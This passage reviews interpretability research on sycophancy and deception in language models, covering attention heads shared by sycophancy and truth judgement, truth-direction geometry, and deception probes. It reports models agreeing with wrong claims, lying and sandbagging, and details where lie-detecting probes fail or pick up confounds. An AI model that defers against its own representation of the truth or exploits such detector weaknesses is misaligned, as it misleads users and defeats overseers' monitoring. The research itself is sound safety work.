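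In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy and on the true-or-false task correlated at 0.993. With instructed lying included, the correlations over 216 connections ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with a different architecture, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. These correlations are very high, but a few strong connections can dominate a correlation of this kind.

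Patching whole heads gave more mixed results. Pandey ranked heads by how far the answer moved when each one received its activation from the correct-claim prompt. The two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is above chance, but a much smaller overlap than the 21 of 32 from the write-based ranking for the same model. How much a head writes is evidently an imperfect guide to how much the answer depends on it.

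### Does silencing the heads show what they do?

In one experiment, Pandey set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. Agreement with wrong claims rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69 to 70 per cent. Zeroing other heads with equally strong outputs changed the answer less than a sixth as much. Pandey concludes that the shared heads control deference rather than knowledge.

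The stable accuracy suggests that the intervention did not simply break the model. It also creates a difficulty for the hypothesis, because if the model uses these heads to recognise any false statement, silencing them should make it worse at doing so. Other components may be able to recognise false statements when no user is pressing for agreement. But then the heads would be necessary for only one of the two tasks, and the tasks would share a mechanism more loosely than the matching connections suggest.

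Silencing the heads increased agreement in Gemma, so they must have been holding it back. Pandey describes the circuit this way when reporting the result, as what the model needs to resist user pressure, but in the paper's conclusion describes the same heads as driving agreement. The Gemma result supports the first description, in which the heads restrain agreement and sycophancy occurs when that restraint is too weak.

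Pandey does have evidence for the other description. The experiment removed every attention head from a model, then restored the shared heads one at a time. Restoring two heads returned Gemma-2-2B to its usual rate of sycophancy, and restoring one head out of 1,600 raised agreement in Phi-4 from 1 to 41 per cent. But a model with almost no working attention can hardly process the user's claim, so a "yes" may be its default answer rather than deference to the user. In Mistral-7B the same procedure never produced agreement, which Pandey attributes to competition from other components.

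Qwen3-8B behaved in the opposite way to Gemma. It agreed with every wrong claim in the held-out test, and silencing the shared heads cut agreement by 61 percentage points. Pandey attributes the sign of the effect to each model's "baseline equilibrium", its initial balance between agreeing and disagreeing. This describes the difference between the two models but doesn't predict which way a new model will move.

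The result also depends on how one silences the heads. Replacing their outputs with average values instead of zeros left Qwen3-8B's agreement rate at 100 per cent. Pandey attributes this to a ceiling, but a ceiling can hide only a rise, and zeroing had already lowered the rate. Halawi and colleagues note that zeroing a head whose output is normally far from zero can push a model into states it never otherwise enters, which may have happened here.

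Qwen3-8B's factual accuracy was 50 per cent before and after the intervention. A model would get the same score on an even mix of true and false statements by guessing or by always answering "true". The result therefore cannot show that the intervention left the model's knowledge intact, so the claim of "deference, not knowledge" depends on Gemma-2-2B and on Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy went from 68.5 to 67.5 per cent.

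Yet Qwen3-8B may also provide the clearest evidence that a model can register an error while agreeing. In Gemma, which usually rejects wrong claims, the heads might be responding to the "no" that the model is about to give. One end of the shared signal in Gemma does favour "neither" and "none", and the other favours "yes" and "agreed". Qwen was going to say yes whether the claim was right or wrong, but a probe that Pandey trained on its activations to tell wrong-claim prompts from correct-claim prompts also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. Qwen's activations therefore distinguished wrong claims even though its answers did not. It is unclear whether the model was deferring to the user or would have said yes to anything.

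### Large models

The shared heads fail the test of necessity in models with 70 billion parameters. When Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, sycophancy rose by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. In Llama-3.3-70B it rose by 3 points.

Pandey offers a reason for each null result. The 57 heads are about 1 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1, and large models often have spare pathways that compensate when a few components are missing. For Llama 3.3, Pandey says the starting rate of only 3.5 per cent left little room for change. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker because the rate was expected to rise, and it could have risen well above 3.5 per cent.

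Other interventions did work at this size. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 27 points in Llama 3.3 and by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1. Replacing the shared heads' activations with those from the correct-claim prompts closed about 13 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in both models, compared with less than 1 per cent for random heads. Pandey describes the heads in large models as causally sufficient but not uniquely necessary. A 13 per cent effect supports the weaker claim that these heads contribute to the answer, but that other parts of the model account for most of the difference.

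The timing of the supposed override changes with model size as well. Pandey used the logit lens to compare prompts on which a model gave in with prompts on which it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two peaked about three-quarters of the way through the model, at more than twice its final value, and Mistral-7B showed a similar peak. Pandey interprets this as evidence that the model computes the right answer before later layers override it. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak.

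Even in the small models, the measure compares two groups of prompts rather than tracking how a single answer changes. A peak shows that the groups differed most at that depth, not that the model ever favoured the right answer on the prompts where it gave in. A late override on those prompts alone would be more likely to widen the difference than to narrow it.

### Less sycophancy, same signal

If sycophancy came from failing to notice errors, training that reduces it should change how the model represents them. Pandey tested this by comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have the same base model but different post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in the earlier release to 3.5 per cent in the later one, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72. Meta may have changed many things between the releases, so the comparison cannot show which part of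 the training reduced sycophancy.

Pandey therefore also ran a controlled experiment on two smaller models, training them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Half of the 1,000 pairs rewarded correcting a user who was wrong and half rewarded agreeing with a user who was right, so the model could not succeed by always disagreeing. A placebo version used the same prompts but shuffled which reply counted as better.

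| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Probe AUROC before | Probe AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 |

The AUROC columns show how well a probe trained on sycophancy prompts separated true statements from false ones. Pandey had decided beforehand to treat any change under 0.05 as no change, and both models stayed within that limit even though their behaviour changed a great deal.

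The experiment is good evidence that a model can become less sycophantic without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. It is weaker evidence that the training left a sycophancy mechanism in place, as Pandey's phrase "masks but does not remove" implies. The training left intact the model's ability to distinguish true from false, which no developer would want to remove, and it adjusted only a small set of added weights in the attention layers.

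Pandey also found the structure before post-training, with seven of the top 15 heads shared in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a similar result for heads with a different function, which make a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one that the prompt hints at. The hint was a user's opinion, a fake earlier answer, an irrelevant fact or a mislabelled example. In three of five models, resetting eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches across all four kinds of hint, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

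Copying the base model's weights for these heads into the post-trained model barely changed how often it gave in, so post-training had not built the behaviour into those weights. About 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a hint, were enough to make a base model follow hints in chat format. In two public training pipelines, the final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. These results are all for multiple-choice questions, and these heads played only a modest part in free-form answers.

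### What might do the overriding

Pandey locates the part that registers the error but attributes the override only to "downstream components". An experiment on Qwen2.5-72B disabled 16 of the layers between attention steps. Disabling several of the late ones changed the answer considerably but had little effect on the shared heads, which suggests that the override has no single location.

According to Chen and colleagues, however, the user's opinion influences the model before it retrieves an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion begins to affect the last token at about layer 12, and the model retrieves an answer only from layer 17. The heads that fetch the answer carry the correct one when the prompt contains no opinion and the user's wrong one when it does. On this account, the opinion leads the model to retrieve "Sydney" from the start, rather than retrieve "Canberra" and then discard it.

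The two accounts are compatible if the signal that Pandey measured represents "this claim is wrong" and not "the answer is Canberra". A model could mark the user's claim as false without retrieving the right answer. Models do seem to suppress the right answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?" and names no alternative. Chen and colleagues found that this question recruits a largely different set of heads, several of which carry the model's original correct answer and appear to suppress it.

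Another possibility is that the user's claim changes the model's answer the way evidence would. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Wrong claims attributed to a credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, shifted the answers much more than the user's own belief did.

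In open models, the researchers then disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, and the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. These results count against the idea that a model privately holds to the right answer and gives in for approval. They don't refute Pandey, whose hypothesis requires no motive. But they make "agrees anyway" a less natural description, since a model that gives too much weight to a claim is making a poor judgement rather than overruling a good one.

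### Opinions with no right answer

Pandey also examined agreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. If the shared heads only detected errors, they should have no role here. In Gemma-2-2B, four heads appeared on all three top-15 lists, for sycophancy, true-or-false statements and opinions, compared with 0.08 expected by chance. But the heads' outputs differed. The opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with a cosine below 0.14 in every model tested (1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are perpendicular). For sycophancy and true-or-false statements, the average cosine over the leading heads ranged from 0.43 to 0.81.

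Pandey takes this to mean that the same heads can write different directions, and offers this as a reply to researchers who have found only limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth. Silencing the heads common to all three lists had small effects on opinions, with opposite signs in different models, so Pandey claims only shared positions here, not a shared circuit.

The directions may not be at right angles in every model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions after a user pushed back. The cosine between them was −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, in line with Pandey's result, but 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B.

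The studies defined their directions differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Baez and colleagues contrasted replies that gave in with replies that held firm, for both facts and opinions. Pandey contrasted wrong claims with correct ones for facts, but agreement with disagreement for opinions. Two directions that track different things could be at right angles even in a model that treats both kinds of agreement the same way.

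### What the contrasts leave out

The same feature of the design limits Pandey's main result. The sycophancy prompts differ in whether the user's claim is correct, not in whether the model gave in. The "factual lying" prompts differ in whether a statement is true, and the model doesn't lie in either version. Both contrasts therefore pick out heads that respond to falsehood in the prompt. Chen and colleagues make this objection to the sycophancy contrast, arguing that heads found by comparing correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion itself.

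Pandey anticipates part of this. The paper uses "lying" for a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, makes no claim about knowledge or intent, and acknowledges that the lying direction is built in the same way as what other researchers call a truth direction. On this definition, the overlap supports the claim that a model assesses a user's statement with much the same heads as it assesses any other statement, which is enough to make blind agreement unlikely in the models tested. Showing that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism would also require evidence that the same process turns the signal into a false answer in both. The nearest evidence comes from instructed lying, where the overlap is usually smaller.

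Pandey did not test sandbagging or hallucination. Extending the experiment to sandbagging would be fairly simple, since researchers could check whether the shared heads respond when a password-locked model gives a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly. Hallucination is harder to fit to this view, because in a sincere error what the model says matches what it represents.

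## The view that the signals overlap only in part

Sycophancy and other falsehoods can share the heads Pandey identified and still differ, because a head can write in more than one direction. Researchers who compare directions instead of heads have found such differences. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both broad and narrow truth directions, and that the direction for sycophancy is far from the others. Natarajan and colleagues go further and advise developers to build a detector for each kind of deception they worry about instead of looking for a universal one.

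### Broad and narrow truth directions

Earlier studies of truth directions seemed to conflict. Some probes trained on simple facts could also detect lies in quite different settings. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and that probes did badly on tasks they weren't trained on.

Ying and colleagues think that researchers on both sides inferred too much. Suppose a probe is trained on true and false sentences about capital cities. The false sentences also pair cities with countries that rarely appear beside them, so the probe will use both falsity and rarity as clues. If it then fails on algebra, a broad truth signal may still exist, mixed in the probe's weights with a clue that works only for capitals. Good transfer doesn't show that there is only one signal either, since a model could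 have a broad signal and several narrow ones.

To test this, they assembled true and false statements of five types:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** Paris is the capital of France.
- **Logical:** if a = b and b = c, then a = c.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** a verdict on whether some described action is wrong.

Each of the first four types has about 1,200 statements, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and the researchers filtered by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 statements from an existing dataset. The researchers inserted every statement as the tested model's reply, so that model did not generate any of them.

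They also built a set of sycophantic lies, in which the model did write the replies:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question in a technical subject and record its answer as its belief.
2. Ask again, this time after a short biography of an expert user who prefers a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the user's answer, count the reply as a lie.
4. Pair it with a reply to the same question and biography in which the user prefers the model's original answer and the model gives it.

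The model agrees with the user in both members of a pair, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B gave in on 8.5 per cent of questions, more often where it had been less confident. The results were much the same for only the questions where it had been fairly confident, and for only those it had first answered correctly.

The biographies are a weakness because they may change what the model represents as true, as well as what it says. One user, for example, is a Stanford physics professor with a doctorate from Princeton, and a model that defers to such a person on a physics question may now represent the professor's answer as correct. The MASK benchmark was designed to avoid this problem.

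The last set, which the researchers call expectation-inverted, defines lying more strangely. They placed each of Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label a true statement such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a lie because it defies that expectation.

### Where transfer fails

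On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the type of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five truth types also did well on the other four, with a probe trained on definitions scoring 0.99 on empirical facts. These probes transferred to some of the older tests of insider trading, sandbagging and lying in a role, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new lying sets.

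The two failures mean different things. Because the expectation-inverted labels are the opposite of the truth, a probe that perfectly tracked truth would score close to 0 on that set, and one that tracked what the user expected would score close to 1. The score was near 0.55, which matches neither, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to disturb the signal the probe reads.

In the reverse direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the truth types. This is well below chance, so reversing its outputs would give about 0.72. Its training examples labeled true statements as lies, and it carried some of that over to ordinary statements. The low score therefore suggests shared information under opposite labels more than an unrelated signal.

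Sycophancy is the better evidence that the signals are separate. A probe trained on sycophantic lies reached only 0.60 on definitional statements, and reversing the labels would not make it useful.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. This shows that a broad direction exists, but not that the model uses it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that performance fell substantially when training covered every task except the one being tested. The two results are compatible, because the probe from Ying and colleagues had seen examples of every domain it was tested on. Together they suggest that a kind of lie nobody has collected examples of would be hard to catch. Ying and colleagues also warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

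### Measuring whether two probes agree

If two probes point in similar directions, each should work on the other's data. Researchers usually measure the similarity with the ordinary cosine, which treats every dimension of the activation space alike. Ying and colleagues use the *Mahalanobis cosine* instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine. Including Σ gives little weight to dimensions along which the data barely vary.

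An invented example shows the difference this can make. Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, so they look unrelated. If the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, the top of the fraction is 100 − 1 = 99 and the bottom is 100 + 1 = 101, so the Mahalanobis cosine is about 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second number, which barely varies, so they rank almost every example in the same order.

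Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations at each position, but the researchers estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 directions.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. The probe trained on the target domain separates those examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must separate them too.

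The measure helps explain why transfer succeeds or fails, but it is not a forecast in the everyday sense. To compute it, researchers need data from the new domain and a probe already trained on that domain, and with that data they could test the old probe directly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a theory of why the relationship is nearly linear, and predicts that it will break down when one class greatly outnumbers the other or when the reference direction is a simple difference of averages.

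The result weakens arguments that rely on ordinary cosines alone. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for example, compares directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models and reports no cosine above 0.31. Such directions could still produce well-correlated scores if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the data barely vary.

### Removing directions one at a time

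To show that broad and narrow directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and looked at what remained. The procedure, stratified iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its weights to a vector v of length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation vector: h′ = h − (h·v)v.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, which gives a series of perpendicular directions that each work across domains.
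4. Do the same for groups of related domains, to remove what only those domains share.
5. Train probes on each domain separately, using whatever remains.

The first broad direction classified between 85 per cent (logical statements) and 100 per cent (insider trading) of examples correctly, and the next few also did well in every domain. Once the shared directions were removed, most of the single-domain probes still did well on their own domain but fell to near chance on the others. Linear probes can therefore find both broad and narrow signals. But because several perpendicular directions each work in every domain, it is hard to speak of a single truth direction.

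Most of the structure seems to lie between the two extremes. In another experiment, the researchers used LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a chosen property, to erase the truth signal for one type of statement at a time. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some types and failed on others, depending on which signal had been erased. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six types. They call the structure a "patchwork", which describes it better than a scale running from broad to narrow.

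### Steering with broad and narrow directions

The broad direction is useful for detection, but steering with it made a model slightly worse on factual questions. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-8B 1,024 such questions, each paired with the correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They measured how steering changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

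Steering along the narrow directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. Steering along the broad direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, which multiplies those odds by about 0.93. The effects were larger where the model was already confident of the correct answer and almost nil where it favoured the wrong one, so steering strengthened correct answers more than it corrected wrong ones.

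The test also favours narrow directions, because all the questions are factual and most of the narrow directions came from factual datasets, while the researchers suspect that the broad direction mixes facts with sycophancy. The narrow direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the broad one. A fairer comparison would involve steering the model with each direction on a range of tasks, including ones where a user pushes for the wrong answer.

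### How post-training moves sycophancy away

A base model learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. The probe directions were also further apart in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may partly explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

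The shift has better evidence than that explanation does. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly. A change in geometry can also accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. In Pandey's experiment, training made two chat models much less sycophantic, while the link between the sycophancy probe and factual truth barely changed. However, the models had already been through post-training, so any separation could have happened earlier.

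Even 0.74 is a modest score, so sycophancy was already some distance from the other truth types before post-training. Part of that distance may arise because the truth sets contain mostly simple facts, whereas many sycophancy questions require calculation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that difficulty alone can separate truth directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could distinguish true from false statements in early layers for simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", but only in much later layers for arithmetic. Probes trained on simple facts also did worse on statements that took more steps to check.

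Testing true and false answers to the same technical questions, with no user opinion in the prompt, would help separate the effect of sycophancy from that of difficulty. Difficulty can't easily explain the drop between base and chat models, though, since the questions are hard for both.

The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the probes' verdicts were almost completely reversed, but by the middle layers the same kind of probe worked well. A study that looked only at an early layer could have concluded that plain and negated statements have opposite truth signals. Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing base and chat models across layers, and they found that the base models consistently did better.

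### A separate probe for each kind of deception

The Apollo probe learns from matched replies to an honest and a deceptive instruction. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of it on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts used as replies, the tokens read and the layer. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7 per cent, the facts for 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens for 0.6 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0 per cent.

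The researchers take this as support for their view that the probes detect intent. The percentages do show that the instructions deserve the most attention, but they depend on the options tried, and the instructions varied widely while there were only three layers. A probe that responded to the instruction's wording rather than intent would also be sensitive to the choice of instruction.

They next asked whether different kinds of deception need different instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. For "pressure dishonesty", the deceptive instruction is to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate, and the honest one is to tell the truth even if it is unwelcome. The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of replies that Gemma had written itself. The table gives the AUROC for five of them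 and the average for all ten.

| Dataset | Default instructions | Best of the 16 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lying about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe for general use averaged 0.721, only 0.032 above the default. Natarajan and colleagues argue against a universal detector because of the gap between 0.721 and 0.797.

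The comparison is uneven. The researchers chose the general probe using held-out examples from three of the datasets. For the 0.797, they ran every specialised probe on each test set and reported whichever did best, so a probe could be picked through luck as well as a good match. One of the datasets has only 54 replies, few enough for the best of 16 probes to look good partly by chance. The researchers call the figure a ceiling for this reason.

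In the simpler of two checks, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so the rankings are not mostly noise. But picking the best probe still requires labelled examples of the deception in question.

The more demanding check used synthetic data for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so the researchers knew in advance which probe should perform best. The matching probe beat the default in 12 cases and ranked in the top three in eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but in half the cases at least three other probes did better than the matching one.

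Some of the 16 kinds also appear to share signals. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were closely correlated, at 0.85 on average. The deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeit evidence. Natarajan and colleagues infer that there are fewer directions for deceptive intent than labels, which is close to the partial overlap Ying and colleagues describe.

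These experiments count against a universal probe built from one instruction pair, but they don't rule out a universal detector in general. Each candidate was trained on a single pair of instructions and a set of simple facts, and none was trained on several kinds of deception at once. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information a detector needs was present in those cases.

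### Transfer between kinds of lie

Work on other models also found poor transfer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, such as hiding a user's gender and denying hazardous knowledge. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47, while probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

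When the model denied knowing how to carry out a dangerous task, the standard probe scored 0.13 or 0.14, well below its average. It usually ranked these lies as more honest than the truthful answers. The activations do distinguish these lies from truthful answers, but in the opposite direction from the lies in the training data.

Instructed and spontaneous lies have more in common. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using prompts that either told the model to deceive or gave it an incentive and let it choose. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

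Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than in the reverse direction. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. A probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.89 on spontaneous deception, not far below the 0.93 of a probe trained on spontaneous examples. But the finer distinction between fabrication, omission and honesty didn't carry over. When Luikham used the instruction-trained probe to separate the three, it recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications. The experiment covers one model, and GPT-4.1 Mini, another model, labelled the spontaneous replies as honest or deceptive.

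### Confounds in the training data

The score of 0.374 on MASK is worse than chance, which usually means that a detector has learned something other than what its designers intended. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt casts the model as a spokesperson for Boeing. When asked whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes, the model answers truthfully, and the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe flags honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

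von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this idea directly. They gave a model a sum and a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the rule and the wrong answer followed it, so truth and obedience pointed in opposite directions. Of the probes they took from earlier work, nearly all scored below 0.5 on Llama 3.3 70B, and several scored below 0.1. These probes had learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying, because an assistant that lies is usually also breaking a rule.

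To break the link, they then trained a linear probe on simple true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the model is instructed to give the wrong answer. For those questions, they labelled the obedient reply "false". When the model played characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, this single probe separated true replies from false ones with an AUROC of about 0.98. The score stayed about the same when true and false replies both followed the same character's instructions, a test on which the default type of Apollo probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

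This result weakens the argument that failed transfer between probes shows separate signals. Two probes can give different results because the model represents two kinds of lie differently, or because each probe learned a different incidental feature of its training set. In the second case, better training data could fix a detector that seemed too narrow.

It also shows that a probe's measured accuracy depends on how a lie is defined. von Klinski and colleagues label a reply a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant. Ying and colleagues label a true statement a lie if the user asked for a false one. A probe that was perfect under the first definition would get every expectation-inverted example wrong under the second.

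The new probe isn't a universal detector yet. Its designers tested it on false statements of fact, but not on sandbagging, insider trading or users who push for a wrong answer. They also found signs of unidentified confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' follow-up-question probe passed all three of their confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when true and false replies followed the same character's instructions.

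### Kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy itself may not be a single behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* distinguishes praise, agreement with a user who is wrong, and agreement with a user who is right. The researchers computed a direction for each, using questions the model could answer correctly.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

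Steering gave similar results. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often Qwen3-30B agreed with wrong claims by an average of 17 percentage points across layers. It changed the other two behaviours by about one point at most. Each behaviour also remained detectable in the later layers after the researchers removed the directions for the others.

The case for separating praise from agreement is strong. The case for two separate kinds of agreement is weaker, because two shared signals could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the model has one direction for agreeing, a, and a perpendicular one for being correct, t. Agreement with a user who is right would then lie along a + t, and agreement with a user who is wrong along a − t. The cosine between the two would be

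(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the claim is correct, t is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. Once the two signals are equally strong, the cosine is 0. Selective steering is also consistent with this account. If the user is right, adding a − t pushes the model towards agreeing and away from the correct answer, so the two effects oppose each other. The measurements show that the model distinguishes right claims from wrong ones when it agrees, as Pandey also argues, but they can be explained without a dedicated mechanism for sycophantic agreement.

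Baez and colleagues divide agreement differently, into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. They trained a probe on each kind and tested each probe on both.

| Model | Trained on | AUROC on factual | AUROC on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

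Opinion and factual sycophancy look largely unified in Gemma and more distinct in Llama, and the steering results support this. In Gemma, a direction taken from one kind changed the other about as much as the other's own direction did. In Llama, the opinion direction could vary the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction could vary it by only 19. With one combined direction, the researchers could lower opinion sycophancy in Llama to 14 per cent before too many replies became unclear, but they reached 7 per cent with two separately adjusted directions.

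Some of the apparent overlap between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma may come from its wording. Baez and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the text of the replies, and on Gemma it scored 0.97 for factual sycophancy and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. When Gemma gives in, it tends to use stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right" for both kinds, so a probe could transfer between them by detecting those phrases. The text classifier scored lower on Llama, at 0.88 and 0.84, so Llama's probes are somewhat better evidence about what happens inside the model.

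Even in Llama, a probe trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 0.92 on each. As with the truth types, one linear probe could cover both kinds when trained on examples of each, although probes trained on only one kind transferred poorly to the other.

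## The view that the gap does not reveal a hidden belief

A probe can be right where a model's output is wrong for reasons unrelated to honesty, even if the model holds no belief that contradicts what it says. Sceptics accept that this gap exists, and most accept that language models might have beliefs. They object that the gap alone doesn't show that a model believed one thing and said another.

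### Disagreement as uncertainty

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of what these disagreements consist of. Earlier researchers had found that probes judge facts slightly more accurately than the models' own answers do, and some had concluded that the models were lying. In one example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe on its activations gives "yes" only a 0.10 probability of being correct.

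The researchers used two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question they recorded the probability that the model's output gave to the correct answer, and the probability that a linear probe gave to it. They called each probability low, middle or high, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds, and named three kinds of disagreement:

- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
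- In heterogeneity, one of the two is confidently right and the other is unsure, so each does better on different questions.
- In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

Only the last kind resembles a lie, and Liu and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks because they make no claim about intent. This kind was rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On both, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, produced a significant number of cases resembling a lie, and the probes also made many errors there.

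| Questions | Model | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
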